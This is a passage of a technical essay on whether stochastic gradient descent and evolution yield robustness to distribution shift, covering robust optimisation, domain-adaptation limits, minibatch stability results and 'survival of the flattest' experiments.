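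Duchi and Namkoong wanted to guard against sampling error, so they make the limit shrink as the sample grows, setting r = ρ/n for n examples. With ρ = 3 and 1,000 examples, the limit covers a rise in the rare cases from 10% to only about 12%. Protecting against a rise to 50% requires a much larger limit. The choice of divergence matters less when the limit is small. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that most divergences then often amount to penalising the variance of the loss.

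In Duchi and Namkoong's classification experiments, robust training improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. They note that training on the average loss usually sacrifices performance on rare classes. Both methods use the same examples, so the difference comes from the training objective.

The current samples therefore contain the information that separates B from A, but a process that only lowers the average loss doesn't use it. Drawing random minibatches doesn't change the average direction of SGD's steps. If SGD tends toward B, it must be because of how individual steps scatter around that average.

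Distributionally robust optimisation prepares for the worst reweighting within its limit, but it does not predict which reweighting will happen. Even a change that has already begun can be hard to identify. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift in the inputs doesn't show how it affects the model, because correct answers often arrive late or never. The same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data, and the two require different responses. For example, the average age in a customer database might rise by five years because older people have signed up, or because an error has added five years to everyone's age.

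### New environments from the same source

A new hospital may have patients unlike any in the training data, so reweighting the old cases may not be enough to describe it. But the old hospitals still provide evidence about the new one if the old and new hospitals are all independent draws from the same probability distribution over environments, each of which is itself a distribution of cases.

Suppose we fix a solution in advance and try it in 59 independent environments, and its loss stays below some acceptable level in every one. If it failed in 5% or more of the environments from this source, the chance of 59 passes in a row would be at most

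0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

So we can say with 95% confidence that the solution fails in fewer than 5% of these environments. We don't need to know what the next environment will be like or how the solution works. We also don't alter the solution, so the calculation measures robustness directly instead of inferring it from breadth.

The solution has to be fixed in advance because a search can pick a lucky winner. Imagine 1,000 candidates that each fail in 5% of environments. About 48 of them would be expected to pass all 59 trials, and a search that kept a candidate with a perfect record would have learned little. The union bound deals with this by adding up the chances that each bad candidate passes. With m environments, the total is at most

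1,000 × 0.95^m

which first drops below 0.05 at m = 194. From then on, we can have 95% confidence in any candidate that passes every trial, including one we chose because it passed. For a million candidates the number is 328, so the requirement grows slowly with the size of the search. Neural networks have continuous parameters and can't be counted in this way, and general theories replace the count with a measure of how flexible the family of possible solutions is.

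*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) treats each environment as a random draw from a source of environments, and the examples as random draws from that environment. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) credits this two-stage model to earlier work by Baxter. The 2011 theorem gives an upper bound on the gap between the average loss on the training environments and the expected loss in a new one from the same source. One part of the bound shrinks as each environment supplies more examples. Another part shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of environments, so halving it takes four times as many environments. Extra examples from the same environments don't reduce this second part.

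Their example was sorting blood cells, whose measurements vary from patient to patient, so each patient counts as an environment. They trained on 1,000 cells from each of 10 patients and tested on 25 other patients. A single classifier trained on all the training cells misclassified 1.41% of cells from the training patients and 2.32% from the new ones. The researchers' method, which also used the distribution of a new patient's unlabelled cells to adjust its decisions, misclassified 2.29% from the new patients. The single classifier is more like the solutions in the LessWrong dispute because it doesn't adapt after the change, and it still classified nearly all of the new patients' cells correctly.

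This setting best supports Wentworth's appeal to many random samples. If a process scores solutions over many independent environments and keeps those with the lowest average loss, it tends to find solutions that do well on average in the next environment from the same source. This doesn't require information about which environment comes next, so the committed-change argument doesn't rule it out.

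But the samples have to be samples of environments. Suppose a network trains on a million photographs from one hospital. Each minibatch contains different photographs, so doing well on many minibatches is evidence about further photographs from that hospital. N is still 1 however many minibatches the training uses, because they all come from the same hospital.

The environments also have to be independent. Fifty-nine consecutive days in a mild summer are not 59 independent draws from the climate, and a lineage that survives them may never have met a frost. A change scheduled by an experimenter is not a draw from the same distribution as the past environments unless the experimenter chooses it to match that distribution. If the bacteria's temperature has varied at random between 30 and 40 °C, a move to 32 or 38 °C is within the range where selection has already acted, though staying there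 for months may still be new. A move to 50 °C is outside that range.

### Average, worst and likely environments

A model can have a low average loss across environments and fail in some of them. Suppose one diagnostic model has a loss of 0.1 in 90% of hospitals and 2 in the other 10%, while another has a loss of 0.3 in all of them. The averages are 0.29 and 0.3, so minimising the average selects the model that fails badly in one hospital out of ten.

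One alternative is to minimise the loss in the worst possible environment. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that this tends to give overly cautious solutions, which sacrifice performance to prepare for very unlikely environments. A finite set of training environments may also not include the worst one, so minimising the worst-case loss requires assumptions about how environments can differ.

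They propose minimising a quantile of the loss instead. One chooses a probability α and looks for the solution with the lowest loss level t such that

P(loss in a new environment ≤ t) ≥ α

With α = 0.95, the first diagnostic model scores 2 and the second scores 0.3, so the second wins. With α = 0.9, the first model scores 0.1 and wins, because all its failures fall within the 10% of hospitals that the criterion excludes. With α = 1, the criterion becomes the worst-case score across all environments except those with zero probability.

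Eastwood and colleagues prove that the quantile estimated from training environments approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples in each grow. The result doesn't assume any particular type of shift, but a precise estimate needs many environments. Their practical algorithm also smooths the observed losses into a curve that extends beyond the largest one. This allows for environments worse than any in training, but how much worse depends on the smoothing method, and choosing that method means making an assumption about the source of the environments.

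### Cases that never appeared

Some changes bring cases that were outside the support of the old environment. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) show how this limits what one can learn even after the change. They trained a model to predict employment from census data in West Virginia. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy could have fallen because Maryland had more of the kinds of people whom the model already classified poorly, because people with the same characteristics had different chances of being employed there, or because Maryland had kinds of people who were rare or absent in West Virginia.

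Cai and colleagues can divide the loss of performance among these explanations only if they have some labelled data from Maryland. They can compare employment patterns between the states only for kinds of people who are common enough in both. If a kind of person is missing from the old West Virginia data, there is no employment rate to compare with Maryland's.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves a stricter limit on domain adaptation, which means using data from one environment to build a predictor for another. The learner gets labelled examples from the old environment and unlabelled examples from the new one, so it has more information about the future than SGD or evolution has before a change.

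One construction uses 12 evenly spaced points on a line. The old examples come from every second point, and all have the label 0. The new examples come from the six points in between. In one possible world all the new points have the label 0, and in another they all have the label 1. The learner gets the same data in both worlds, so it must give the same answers. If it answers 1 for four of the new points and 0 for the other two, its error is 4/6 in the first world and 2/6 in the second.

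Whatever the learner answers, its errors in the two worlds add up to 1, because every answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. Its average error across the two is therefore ½, no better than chance, and its error in at least one of them is ½ or more. Allowing for the randomness of the samples, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that for every learner there is a world in which its error is at least ½ with probability at least ½. Like awenonian's flasks, these worlds have the same past and different futures.

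The construction satisfies two conditions that might seem to make the task easy. The two environments look almost alike, because with enough points packed closely together, every interval on the line contains nearly the same share of old and new cases. The rule that links a point to its label also stays the same, but the learner has never seen it applied to the new points. The result doesn't depend on the new points being impossible in the old environment. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving them a very small probability there wouldn't change what the examples demonstrate. With a finite sample, the learner would still probably never see them.

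Knowing which inputs are coming can even do harm. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that look the same in training and differ only in the labels of the new inputs. In both, the learner reweights its old examples to match the new inputs. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and labelled 1, except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which are labelled 0. The learner must choose a cut-off, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cut-off on the old data is 0.7, which is wrong only above 0.9. If all the new inputs lie above 0.9, reweighting leads the learner to answer 1 for them. This reduces its error on the new inputs from 1 to nearly 0 if their labels are still 1, but raises it from 0 to nearly 1 if the labels have changed to 0.

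Other techniques hide which environment each input came from, so that old and new inputs look alike to the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this cannot create labels where the old environment provided no information. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that some labelled examples from the new environment could change the situation drastically, but a process has none before the change.

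### What assumptions and built-in preferences can add

Ben-David and colleagues cite an earlier result that domain adaptation can succeed if the old and new inputs are similar, in a sense that depends on the family of classifiers, and a single classifier in that family does well in both environments. In the 12-point example, suppose we know that some cut-off works well on both sets of points. The new points lie between the old ones, so no cut-off can answer 0 on all the old points and 1 on all the new ones. We can therefore rule out the world where the new labels are 1, which we could not do from the data alone.

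Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even with very strong assumptions about how two environments relate, the number of samples needed to adapt from one to the other can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings most of these samples can be unlabelled, but they still have to come from the new environment.

Causal assumptions can allow for larger changes. Eastwood and colleagues describe work that assumes the process producing the correct answer stays fixed while everything else may change. Under that assumption, a predictor that relies only on the causes of the answer can keep working. For example, one could predict ice on a bridge from the temperature or from the number of salt lorries on the road. The two predictors might be equally accurate in data collected before the council cuts the lorry budget, but only the temperature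 still works afterwards.

Ordinary training also favors some solutions for reasons that don't come from the data. In the earlier example with an unused input, the data leave that input's weight undetermined, but a penalty on large weights would set it to zero. This helps if the input is irrelevant when it later varies, but if the correct answer depends on it, the penalty has removed a weight that might have been useful.

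A preference for broad solutions could work in the same way. If SGD or evolution favours broad solutions for reasons unrelated to future change, and those solutions happen to handle unfamiliar cases well, the process will produce some robustness to changes that its samples never covered. The old samples can't establish whether broad solutions will handle those cases well, because that depends on the new environment.

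## What does gradient descent gain from random batches?

Wentworth replied to awenonian that SGD optimises over many random samples, which should favour robustness. Minibatches don't change the average direction of the steps, so any such effect has to come from how individual steps vary. We can look for it without changing the data distribution by training one model with SGD and another with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at each step. If both train on the same examples, we can check whether they reach different solutions and whether SGD's are more robust.

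### Drift towards regions with less noise

Wentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, gave a rough reason to expect random batches to make a difference. If part of a network helps on only some examples, training will tend to remove it on batches where it doesn't help, while parts that help consistently will stay.

His mathematical argument treats SGD as a random walk whose steps are larger in some places than in others. A grain of pollen in unevenly heated water gets knocked about more where the water is hot. It soon leaves the hot regions and lingers in the cold ones, so it tends to drift towards the cold. In SGD, the variance of the gradient from batch to batch plays the part of heat. For one parameter and batches of B examples, the extra drift is

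−½ × (η/B) × (slope of the gradient variance)

and it acts alongside the ordinary movement down the slope of the loss.

Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that uneven noise doesn't always have this effect. Air molecules get stuck in the gaps of a rock pile, yet the air there is no denser than in the rest of the room. Wentworth replied with a random walk along a row of positions, where the walker leaves some positions more slowly than others and spends the most time at the ones it leaves most slowly. This walk doesn't describe the air molecules, because they enter the rock pile no faster than they leave it. It fits SGD better, because SGD computes each gradient at the parameters it is about to leave.

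Wentworth wrote that he had little theory or evidence about what the drift favours besides low gradient noise, but he suspected that it favours modular models. His formula also assumes small steps, but some of the clearest differences between SGD and full-batch descent appear when steps are large.

### Two minima with the same average curvature

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, asked which minima SGD can stay at. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and θ = 0 fits every training example perfectly. Near that point, the loss on example i is ½aᵢθ², where aᵢ is the curvature for that example. A step of SGD on this example alone changes θ to

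(1 − ηaᵢ)θ

Averaged over the examples, this is (1 − ηa)θ, where a is the mean curvature. Full-batch descent moves θ to exactly that point. But the average position can be close to zero while individual runs are far away on either side, so Wu and colleagues track the average of θ² instead. Each step multiplies it by

E[(1 − ηaᵢ)²] = 1 − 2ηa + η²E[aᵢ²] = (1 − ηa)² + η²s²

Here s is the standard deviation of the curvatures, which Wu and colleagues call the non-uniformity, and the last step uses E[aᵢ²] = a² + s². If the factor is above 1, the average squared distance from the minimum grows exponentially. Full-batch descent has no s² term, so the distance doesn't grow as long as a is at most 2/η.

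We can compare two minima, each with a mean curvature of 1, at a learning rate of 0.5. At the uniform minimum, every example has a curvature of 1. At the concentrated minimum, a tenth of the examples have a curvature of 10 and the rest have a curvature of 0.

| | Uniform | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean curvature, a | 1 | 1 |
| Non-uniformity, s | 0 | 3 |
| Factor on θ² per step, full batch | 0.25 | 0.25 |
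| Average factor on θ² per step, one example at a time | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Mean curvature if the rare tenth becomes half the data | 1 | 5 |

At the concentrated minimum, an average of nine in ten SGD steps leave θ unchanged, and the other multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. Each step therefore multiplies θ² by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5 on average, so SGD moves away from this minimum. It can stay only at the uniform minimum, although full-batch descent converges to either.

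Wentworth's drift formula wrongly predicts a drift towards the concentrated minimum in this case, because the gradient variance near it is 9θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. The formula is an approximation that assumes small steps, and a step here can multiply θ by −4.

An average of squares can also be misleading, because a few extreme runs can dominate it. If half the examples have a curvature of 1.8 and half have 5, the multipliers are 0.1 and −1.5. The average of θ² then grows by 13% per step even though a typical run shrinks towards zero. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) uses a different stability condition, that an exponent must be negative. In one dimension, the exponent for a typical run is the average logarithm of the multiplier's absolute value. For the concentrated minimum this is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, so typical runs also move away from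 that minimum.

Wu and colleagues built a similar example with two valleys, at x = 0 and x = 1, and two training examples. Both valleys have a mean curvature of 2. At x = 0 both examples have that curvature, while at x = 1 their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. With a learning rate of 0.7, full-batch descent stayed in whichever valley it started near. SGD always left x = 1 and settled at x = 0, even when it started 0.00001 away from x = 1, and it never moved from x = 0 to x = 1.

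awenonian had claimed that an optimiser would not prefer the more robust of two equally broad optima. If breadth means the curvature of the average loss, SGD does have a preference here, and the last row of the table connects it to robustness. At exactly θ = 0, every example has zero loss, so changing how common the examples are makes no difference. In practice, training stops a little way off. If the rare tenth then becomes half the data, the loss rises fivefold near the concentrated minimum and not at all near the uniform one.

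awenonian could reply that this is still breadth, measured on each batch's loss instead of the average loss. That is a fair description, but full-batch descent doesn't select for this kind of breadth, so Wentworth was right that random samples add something. What they add in this example is protection against changes in how common the existing cases are.

### The effect of batch size and learning rate

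The concentrated minimum is unstable only under some training settings. If the learning rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the factor on θ² falls from 2.5 to 0.9, and SGD can stay there. With the original learning rate and batches of four from a large dataset, the factor is about 0.81, because averaging four examples divides the s² term by four. Wu and colleagues summarise the requirements for batches much smaller than the dataset as

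a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √B/η (approximately)

A minimum must meet both conditions to be stable, but it can meet both and still be unstable. Raising the learning rate tightens both limits, while reducing the batch size tightens only the limit on non-uniformity.

Sampling can matter even more when there are many parameters. Suppose each of 100 examples curves the loss along a different direction, with a curvature of 100. The average loss then has a curvature of only 1 in each direction, so full-batch descent with a learning rate of 0.5 halves its distance from the minimum at every step. At the same learning rate, a step on one example multiplies the distance along that example's direction by 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.

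*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) expresses this kind of limit in terms of the trace of the Hessian. SGD tends to select minima whose trace is at most 2/η, regardless of the number of parameters or examples. In the example, the trace is 100, which is above the limit of 4. Full-batch descent limits only the largest curvature, which is 1 here.

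### Stability in trained networks

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on small image classifiers, mostly with 1,000 training images. Full-batch descent tended to find minima almost as sharp as stability allowed. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, a learning rate of 0.1 gave an average sharpness of 19.6, just below the stability limit of 20. Flatter minima existed, since larger learning rates found them. So full-batch descent avoided minima that were too sharp to be stable, but it did not tend toward the flattest of the rest.

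SGD found solutions with lower non-uniformity. In a network classifying aeroplanes and cars, full-batch descent gave a non-uniformity of about 350, while SGD with batches of four gave about 100, below its predicted limit of 200. SGD's solutions were also flatter, which the theory doesn't directly explain. However, Wu and colleagues found that sharpness and non-uniformity rose and fell together in their networks, so a limit on non-uniformity may in practice also restrict sharpness.

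They also started SGD from a solution that full-batch descent had found, using FashionMNIST data with 200 randomly labelled images added. The starting solution had a non-uniformity of 51.7. With batches of four, the limit on non-uniformity was 20, and SGD quickly left for a flatter region. With batches of 100, the limit was 100, and SGD stayed. Accuracy on new images rose from 71.4% at the starting solution to 72.4% with batches of four. But full-batch descent with a learning rate three times as large reached 72.7%, so random batches weren't needed for a gain of that size. The new images were ordinary test images, so these accuracies don't measure robustness to a changed distribution.

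Stability also seems to constrain networks before they reach a minimum. During full-batch training, the largest curvature usually rises until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. With SGD it levels off lower, and smaller batches lower it further. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for the quantity that settles at 2/η when training uses minibatches. They measured the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient:

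batch sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian for one batch. In classifiers trained on small photographs and house numbers, this quantity rose to about 2/η and stayed near it, whatever the batch size. At the concentrated minimum it equals 10, far above the limit of 4 at a learning rate of 0.5.

Fluctuations in SGD can come from differences between batches as well as from high curvature. In the earlier example with targets of 1 and 3, SGD keeps moving around 2 because the two examples pull in opposite directions, and it would do so even in a very flat valley. Andreyev and Beneventano separated the two causes by raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size during training. The fluctuations grew and then settled if differences between batches caused them. If curvature caused them, the change threw the parameters out of the region, which happened only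 when it came after batch sharpness had reached 2/η.

### A penalty on disagreement between batches

Random batches also affect training when steps are too small to cause instability. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) studied the average path of SGD over an epoch (one pass through the data) in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

With two batches and one parameter, we can see where the effect comes from. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two batches at the starting point, and H₁ and H₂ their curvatures. The step on batch 1 moves the parameter by −ηg₁. This changes the gradient of batch 2 by about −ηH₂g₁ before SGD uses it. The total movement is therefore

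−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

If batch 2 comes first, the last term is η²H₁g₂, so its average over the two orders is ½η²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂). A perfectly smooth descent of the average loss would instead have ½η²(H₁ + H₂)(g₁ + g₂), which also contains H₁g₁ and H₂g₂. Compared with the smooth path, SGD moves by an additional −½η²(H₁g₁ + H₂g₂) on average. This points down the slope of g₁² + g₂², because the slope of g² is 2Hg.

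For m batches, average SGD behaves like a smooth descent of the modified loss

C + (η/4m) Σ‖∇C_k‖²

where C is the ordinary loss and C_k is the loss on batch k. The penalty splits into two parts:

(η/4)‖∇C‖² + (η/4m) Σ‖∇C_k − ∇C‖²

The first part depends on the mean gradient, and full-batch descent has it too. The second part depends on how much the gradient varies between batches, so only SGD has it. When the dataset is much larger than a batch, it is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size.

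If every batch has its minimum at the same point, every batch gradient there is zero, and so is the whole penalty. This is true of both the uniform and concentrated minima, so the modified loss doesn't rank one above the other. The penalty can still affect which minimum SGD approaches, because it isn't zero along the way. The stability condition can distinguish the two minima because it depends on curvature, which isn't zero there.

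When the losses on different examples have different minima, the penalty can change where training ends. Suppose the losses on two examples are ½θ² and (3/2)(θ − 4)². Their average is lowest at θ = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch, the modified loss is lowest at about 3.07, and an exact calculation gives 3.08 as SGD's average position at the end of each epoch. Moving from 3 to 3.08 lowers the loss on the second example from 1.5 to 1.27 but raises the loss on the first from 4.5 to 4.74.

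The loss has risen on the example where it was already higher. Distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst reweighting, would move θ the other way. SGD's penalty favours agreement between gradients, which is different from equal losses. So we can't assume that random batches would lead SGD to the earlier solution B, which did equally well on common and rare cases.

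Smith and colleagues tested whether the penalty explains the benefits of a larger learning rate. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a very low learning rate and explicitly added the penalty to the loss. Accuracy on new photographs rose significantly. The added penalty worked best at a strength of 1/64, which was also the best learning rate for ordinary SGD.

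In another experiment, training took 16 smaller steps on each batch before moving to the next. The random-walk picture, which Wentworth also used, predicts that this would work about as well as taking one larger step. But the best accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, even though the network received 16 times as many updates. This suggests that the length of each step matters, not just the amount of noise.

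The theory describes the average over many possible batch orders rather than a single run. It assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches in an epoch is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. It doesn't cover the oscillations that appear close to instability, where the results of Wu and colleagues apply.

### From stable training to small input changes

A network at a stable minimum could still be sensitive to changes in its inputs. Ma and Ying linked SGD's stability to input sensitivity through the inequality described earlier, in which a flat minimum limits the network's average sensitivity to its inputs if the first layer's weights are not too large.

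They considered higher moments of the distance from the minimum, not only its average square. A minimum is stable to order k if the k-th moment doesn't blow up. For squared error and a perfect fit, they prove that such a minimum satisfies

average of g²ᵏ ≤ 2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹/ηᵏ

for every parameter, where g is how fast the network's output on an example changes with that parameter. With one parameter, g² is the example's curvature. Setting k = 1 limits the mean curvature to 2/η, which full-batch descent also does. The extra information from random batches comes in at k = 2, which limits the average squared curvature to 4B/η².

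With a learning rate of 0.5 and one example per batch, that limit is 16. If 1% of the examples have a curvature of 100 and the rest have none, the mean is still 1, but the average squared curvature is 100, so SGD can't be stable there. The bound isn't tight, however. The concentrated minimum, which we saw is unstable, has an average squared curvature of only 10.

With further assumptions about smoothness, Ma and Ying then use these limits to bound how much the output can change for any input close enough to a training example. The bound applies to each input separately, so it covers shifts that differ from one image to the next, which no single change in the weights can match. This is close to what Wentworth meant by surviving small changes in the environment, provided the correct answers stay the same.

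How strong the bound is depends on the order of stability. It contains the factor

(2nw/B)^(1/2k)

for n examples and w parameters. With 10,000 examples, a million parameters and one example per batch, the factor is about 141,000 for k = 1 and 3.3 for k = 10. But stability to the tenth order is hard to satisfy. If just one example in 10,000 multiplies the distance by −4, it adds 4¹⁰/10,000, or about 105, to the average tenth power of the multiplier, which has to stay at or below 1. Ma and Ying assume that SGD finds a minimum with the required stability; they don't prove that it will.

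In their experiments on two image datasets, networks that were less sensitive to their parameters were also less sensitive to their inputs, and larger learning rates and smaller batches tended to reduce both sensitivities. They also checked whether the first layer's weights grew enough to make the inequality useless. In a network trained on FashionMNIST, the size of these weights rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps, with almost no growth in the last 30,000. So ordinary training did not produce the extreme rescaling that can change a network's flatness without changing the function it computes.

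### What else determines the solution

All of these effects depend on examples from the present distribution. In the earlier case where x₂ is always 0, it is 0 in every batch, so the solutions with w₂ = 0 and w₂ = 3 have the same non-uniformity and random batches can't separate them either. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, would still favor w₂ = 0.

awenonian's committed-change argument also still holds, because non-uniformity, batch size and learning rate don't depend on which change somebody has scheduled.

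The starting point also affects which minimum SGD reaches. In a comment under *SGD's Bias*, Wentworth pointed out that a flat basin takes up more of parameter space, so random initial parameters are more likely to land in one. Training could therefore favor flat basins somewhat even without batch noise. The stability conditions don't determine which of several stable minima SGD reaches, so the result can depend on the path from the starting point.

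Changing the optimiser can weaken the stability limits or remove them. Some methods divide each step by an estimate of the local curvature. With one parameter and an exact estimate, a full-batch step changes θ to (1 − η)θ, whatever the curvature, so every minimum is stable if η is at most 2. When Wu and colleagues trained a network with L-BFGS, a method of this type, it always reached relatively sharp minima. Starting from its best solution, which scored 69.5% on new images, SGD moved to a flatter one that scored 73.3%. Wu and colleagues suspected that sharper minima might also explain why adaptive methods, which rescale each parameter's steps, sometimes did worse on new examples, but said this needed more work. Andreyev and Beneventano cite evidence that Adam, an adaptive method, has its own stability threshold when it uses full batches.

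Large batches weaken the part of the effect that comes from sampling. Smith and colleagues found that different batch sizes gave similar accuracy when η/B was the same, as their formula predicts. They expected this to fail for very large batches, where the penalty on the mean gradient becomes the larger term, but they didn't have the computing power to check.

Unlike the models in these examples, a language model can't predict every next word with certainty, because several words can reasonably follow the same text. As a commenter under Wentworth's post observed, the remaining errors would keep adding noise to the gradients. The batches then might not share a minimum, and the gradient-variance penalty might not vanish at the end of training. The stability results of Wu and colleagues and of Ma and Ying both assume a shared minimum, and both groups ran their experiments on image classifiers,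 so we can't use their figures to estimate how much robustness a language model gains from random batches.

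## What does evolution gain from random mutation and recombination?

Mutation varies the solution itself, even in a habitat that never changes, whereas random minibatches vary the examples that SGD uses to evaluate its parameters. A parent's offspring have slightly different genotypes, and the share of them that work depends on how broad the parent's fitness peak is. Evolution can therefore select for breadth, as awenonian accepted. It needs no memory to do this, because the mutated offspring are a sample of the genotypes around the parent.

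### How mutation rewards breadth

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, compare two genotypes, A and B, that replicate equally fast. One in ten of A's mutations and one in five of B's are harmless, and the rest are lethal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring and 60% of B's survive. B's descendants inherit the same tolerance, so B's lineage grows about 1.1 times as fast as A's. If nearly every offspring carries a mutation, B's lineage grows about twice as fast.

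More generally, let U be the average number of new mutations per genome and d the fraction of mutations that are lethal. An offspring then gets an average of U·d lethal mutations. If mutations occur independently, the chance of getting none is exp(−U·d), so a lineage grows at an effective rate of

w·exp(−U·d)

where w is its growth rate without mutation. A slower genotype can win if it loses fewer offspring.

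| Mutations per genome, U | Fast and fragile (w = 1.2, d = 0.9) | Slow and robust (w = 1.0, d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The two rates are equal when U = ln(1.2)/(0.9 − 0.3), or about 0.30. Above that, the robust genotype wins.

If every mutation is lethal, d is 1 for all genotypes and breadth makes no difference. Kimura and Maruyama concluded in 1966 that the average fitness of an asexual population depends only on its mutation rate and its fastest replicator, whatever the fitness landscape looks like. Wilke and Adami point out that this result assumes that the fastest replicator has no neutral mutations (mutations that leave fitness unchanged).

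### Equally fit genotypes

Mutation can also affect genotypes with exactly the same fitness differently. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) treats such genotypes as points on a neutral network, linking any two that differ by a single mutation. In this model, all genotypes outside the network have much lower fitness.

A network of five genotypes might have one hub linked to four outer genotypes that have no other links. The hub has four neutral neighbours and each outer genotype has one, so the average genotype has 1.6. In a large population, a third of the functional members end up at the hub and a sixth at each outer genotype, so the average member has two neutral neighbours. The hub's share is larger because fewer of its own mutants die and because it receives mutants from all four outer genotypes.

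van Nimwegen and colleagues prove that, in a very large population, this average equals the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which genotypes are linked. It depends only on the shape of the network. A higher mutation rate makes no difference to where the population settles, provided that most of it stays on the network.

Small populations behave differently when Mμ is far below 1, where M is the population size and μ is the chance that an offspring carries a mutation. Almost every member then has the same genotype, and a new neutral mutant has a 1/M chance of taking over, however many neutral neighbours it has. The population therefore moves through the network, spending equal time at each genotype, so its long-run average number of neutral neighbours in the example is only 1.6.

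van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the theory on simulated RNA, a molecule whose sequence of units makes it fold into a particular shape. They looked at sequences of 18 units that fold into one target shape, and found a neutral network of 51,028. Each sequence has 54 possible single mutants, of which an average of 12.0 are neutral. The theory predicted that a large population would reach 15.7. Simulated populations came up to this figure when Mμ was about 500, whether they started from fragile or robust sequences. Evolution had raised the share of neutral mutations from 22% to 29% without any gain in the fitness of individual sequences.

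Szöllősi and Derényi (2008), in *Congruent evolution of genetic and environmental robustness in microRNA*, say that direct selection for mutational robustness requires the effective population size times the mutation rate per unit of sequence to be well above 1. RNA viruses can reach this level, but few organisms do. Comparable figures, which multiply this product by two or four, are about 0.2 for the bacterium *E. coli*, 0.015 for fruit flies and 0.001 for humans, so direct selection for mutational robustness should be very weak in animals. The title of *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) states a similar condition for proteins.

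### Survival of the flattest

Wilke and Adami describe a 2001 experiment in which mutation favoured broad peaks even when the organisms on them copied themselves much more slowly. The experiment used digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for limited resources. The researchers kept 40 evolved strains for 1,000 generations in two environments that were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other.

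Strains from the low-mutation environment tended to replicate faster. In 12 pairs they were at least 50% faster, and in two of those pairs more than ten times as fast. The members of each of these 12 pairs then competed at various mutation rates. The faster strain always won at low rates and died out at high ones. In one pair, the slower strain took the lead at a mutation rate of about 1.25.

The researchers named this effect "survival of the flattest". *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues against contrasting this with "survival of the fittest". When mutations are common, robustness to them is a component of fitness, just as replication speed is. A strain on a flat peak then wins by ordinary natural selection, because it is the fittest.

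Neural networks that copy themselves give a similar result. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, mutation rates were high, and over time lethal mutations became rarer while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. But a high mutation rate doesn't guarantee that the population on the flatter peak wins. In the simulations of *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat peaks in every pairing except one, where the steep-peak population could barely sustain itself at the mutation rate used.

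### Tests in viruses and viroids

In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) tested the effect in vesicular stomatitis virus. They grew two populations with different histories, each from a single clone, for about 100 generations in the same laboratory environment. Population A contained the fittest individuals but also many unfit ones, whereas population B's members clustered around intermediate fitness.

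A won when the two competed under ordinary conditions. Sanjuán and colleagues then added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations. B did better as the dose rose and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also shifted the competition towards B, which makes it less likely that B was merely resistant to 5-fluorouracil.

In another experiment, the researchers kept 24 lineages from each population very small for about 25 generations. In such small lineages, chance matters more than selection, so harmful mutations build up. The lineages from A lost more fitness than those from B. The estimated rates of harmful mutation did not differ significantly, but the average harm per mutation was about seven times as large in A as in B.

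B's advantage is hard to explain with the classical theory, in which the harm per mutation has no effect on average fitness. Suppose each genome gains an average of 0.5 harmful mutations per generation, and that each cuts fitness by 50% in one population and by 5% in another. Selection removes the milder mutations more slowly, so at equilibrium members of the first population carry an average of one harmful mutation and members of the second carry ten. Average fitness is then about 61% of the maximum in both.

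This calculation assumes a very large population and leaves out mutations that restore a damaged genotype. Sanjuán and colleagues argue that the classical formula fails at high mutation rates because repeated and restoring mutations matter there. Milder mutations would also help for a while after a sudden rise in the mutation rate, because they build up slowly.

Their experiment tested selection between populations that already differed in robustness, so it doesn't show that frequent mutation produced B's robustness. The digital organisms are better evidence for that, because the two strains in each pair shared an ancestor.

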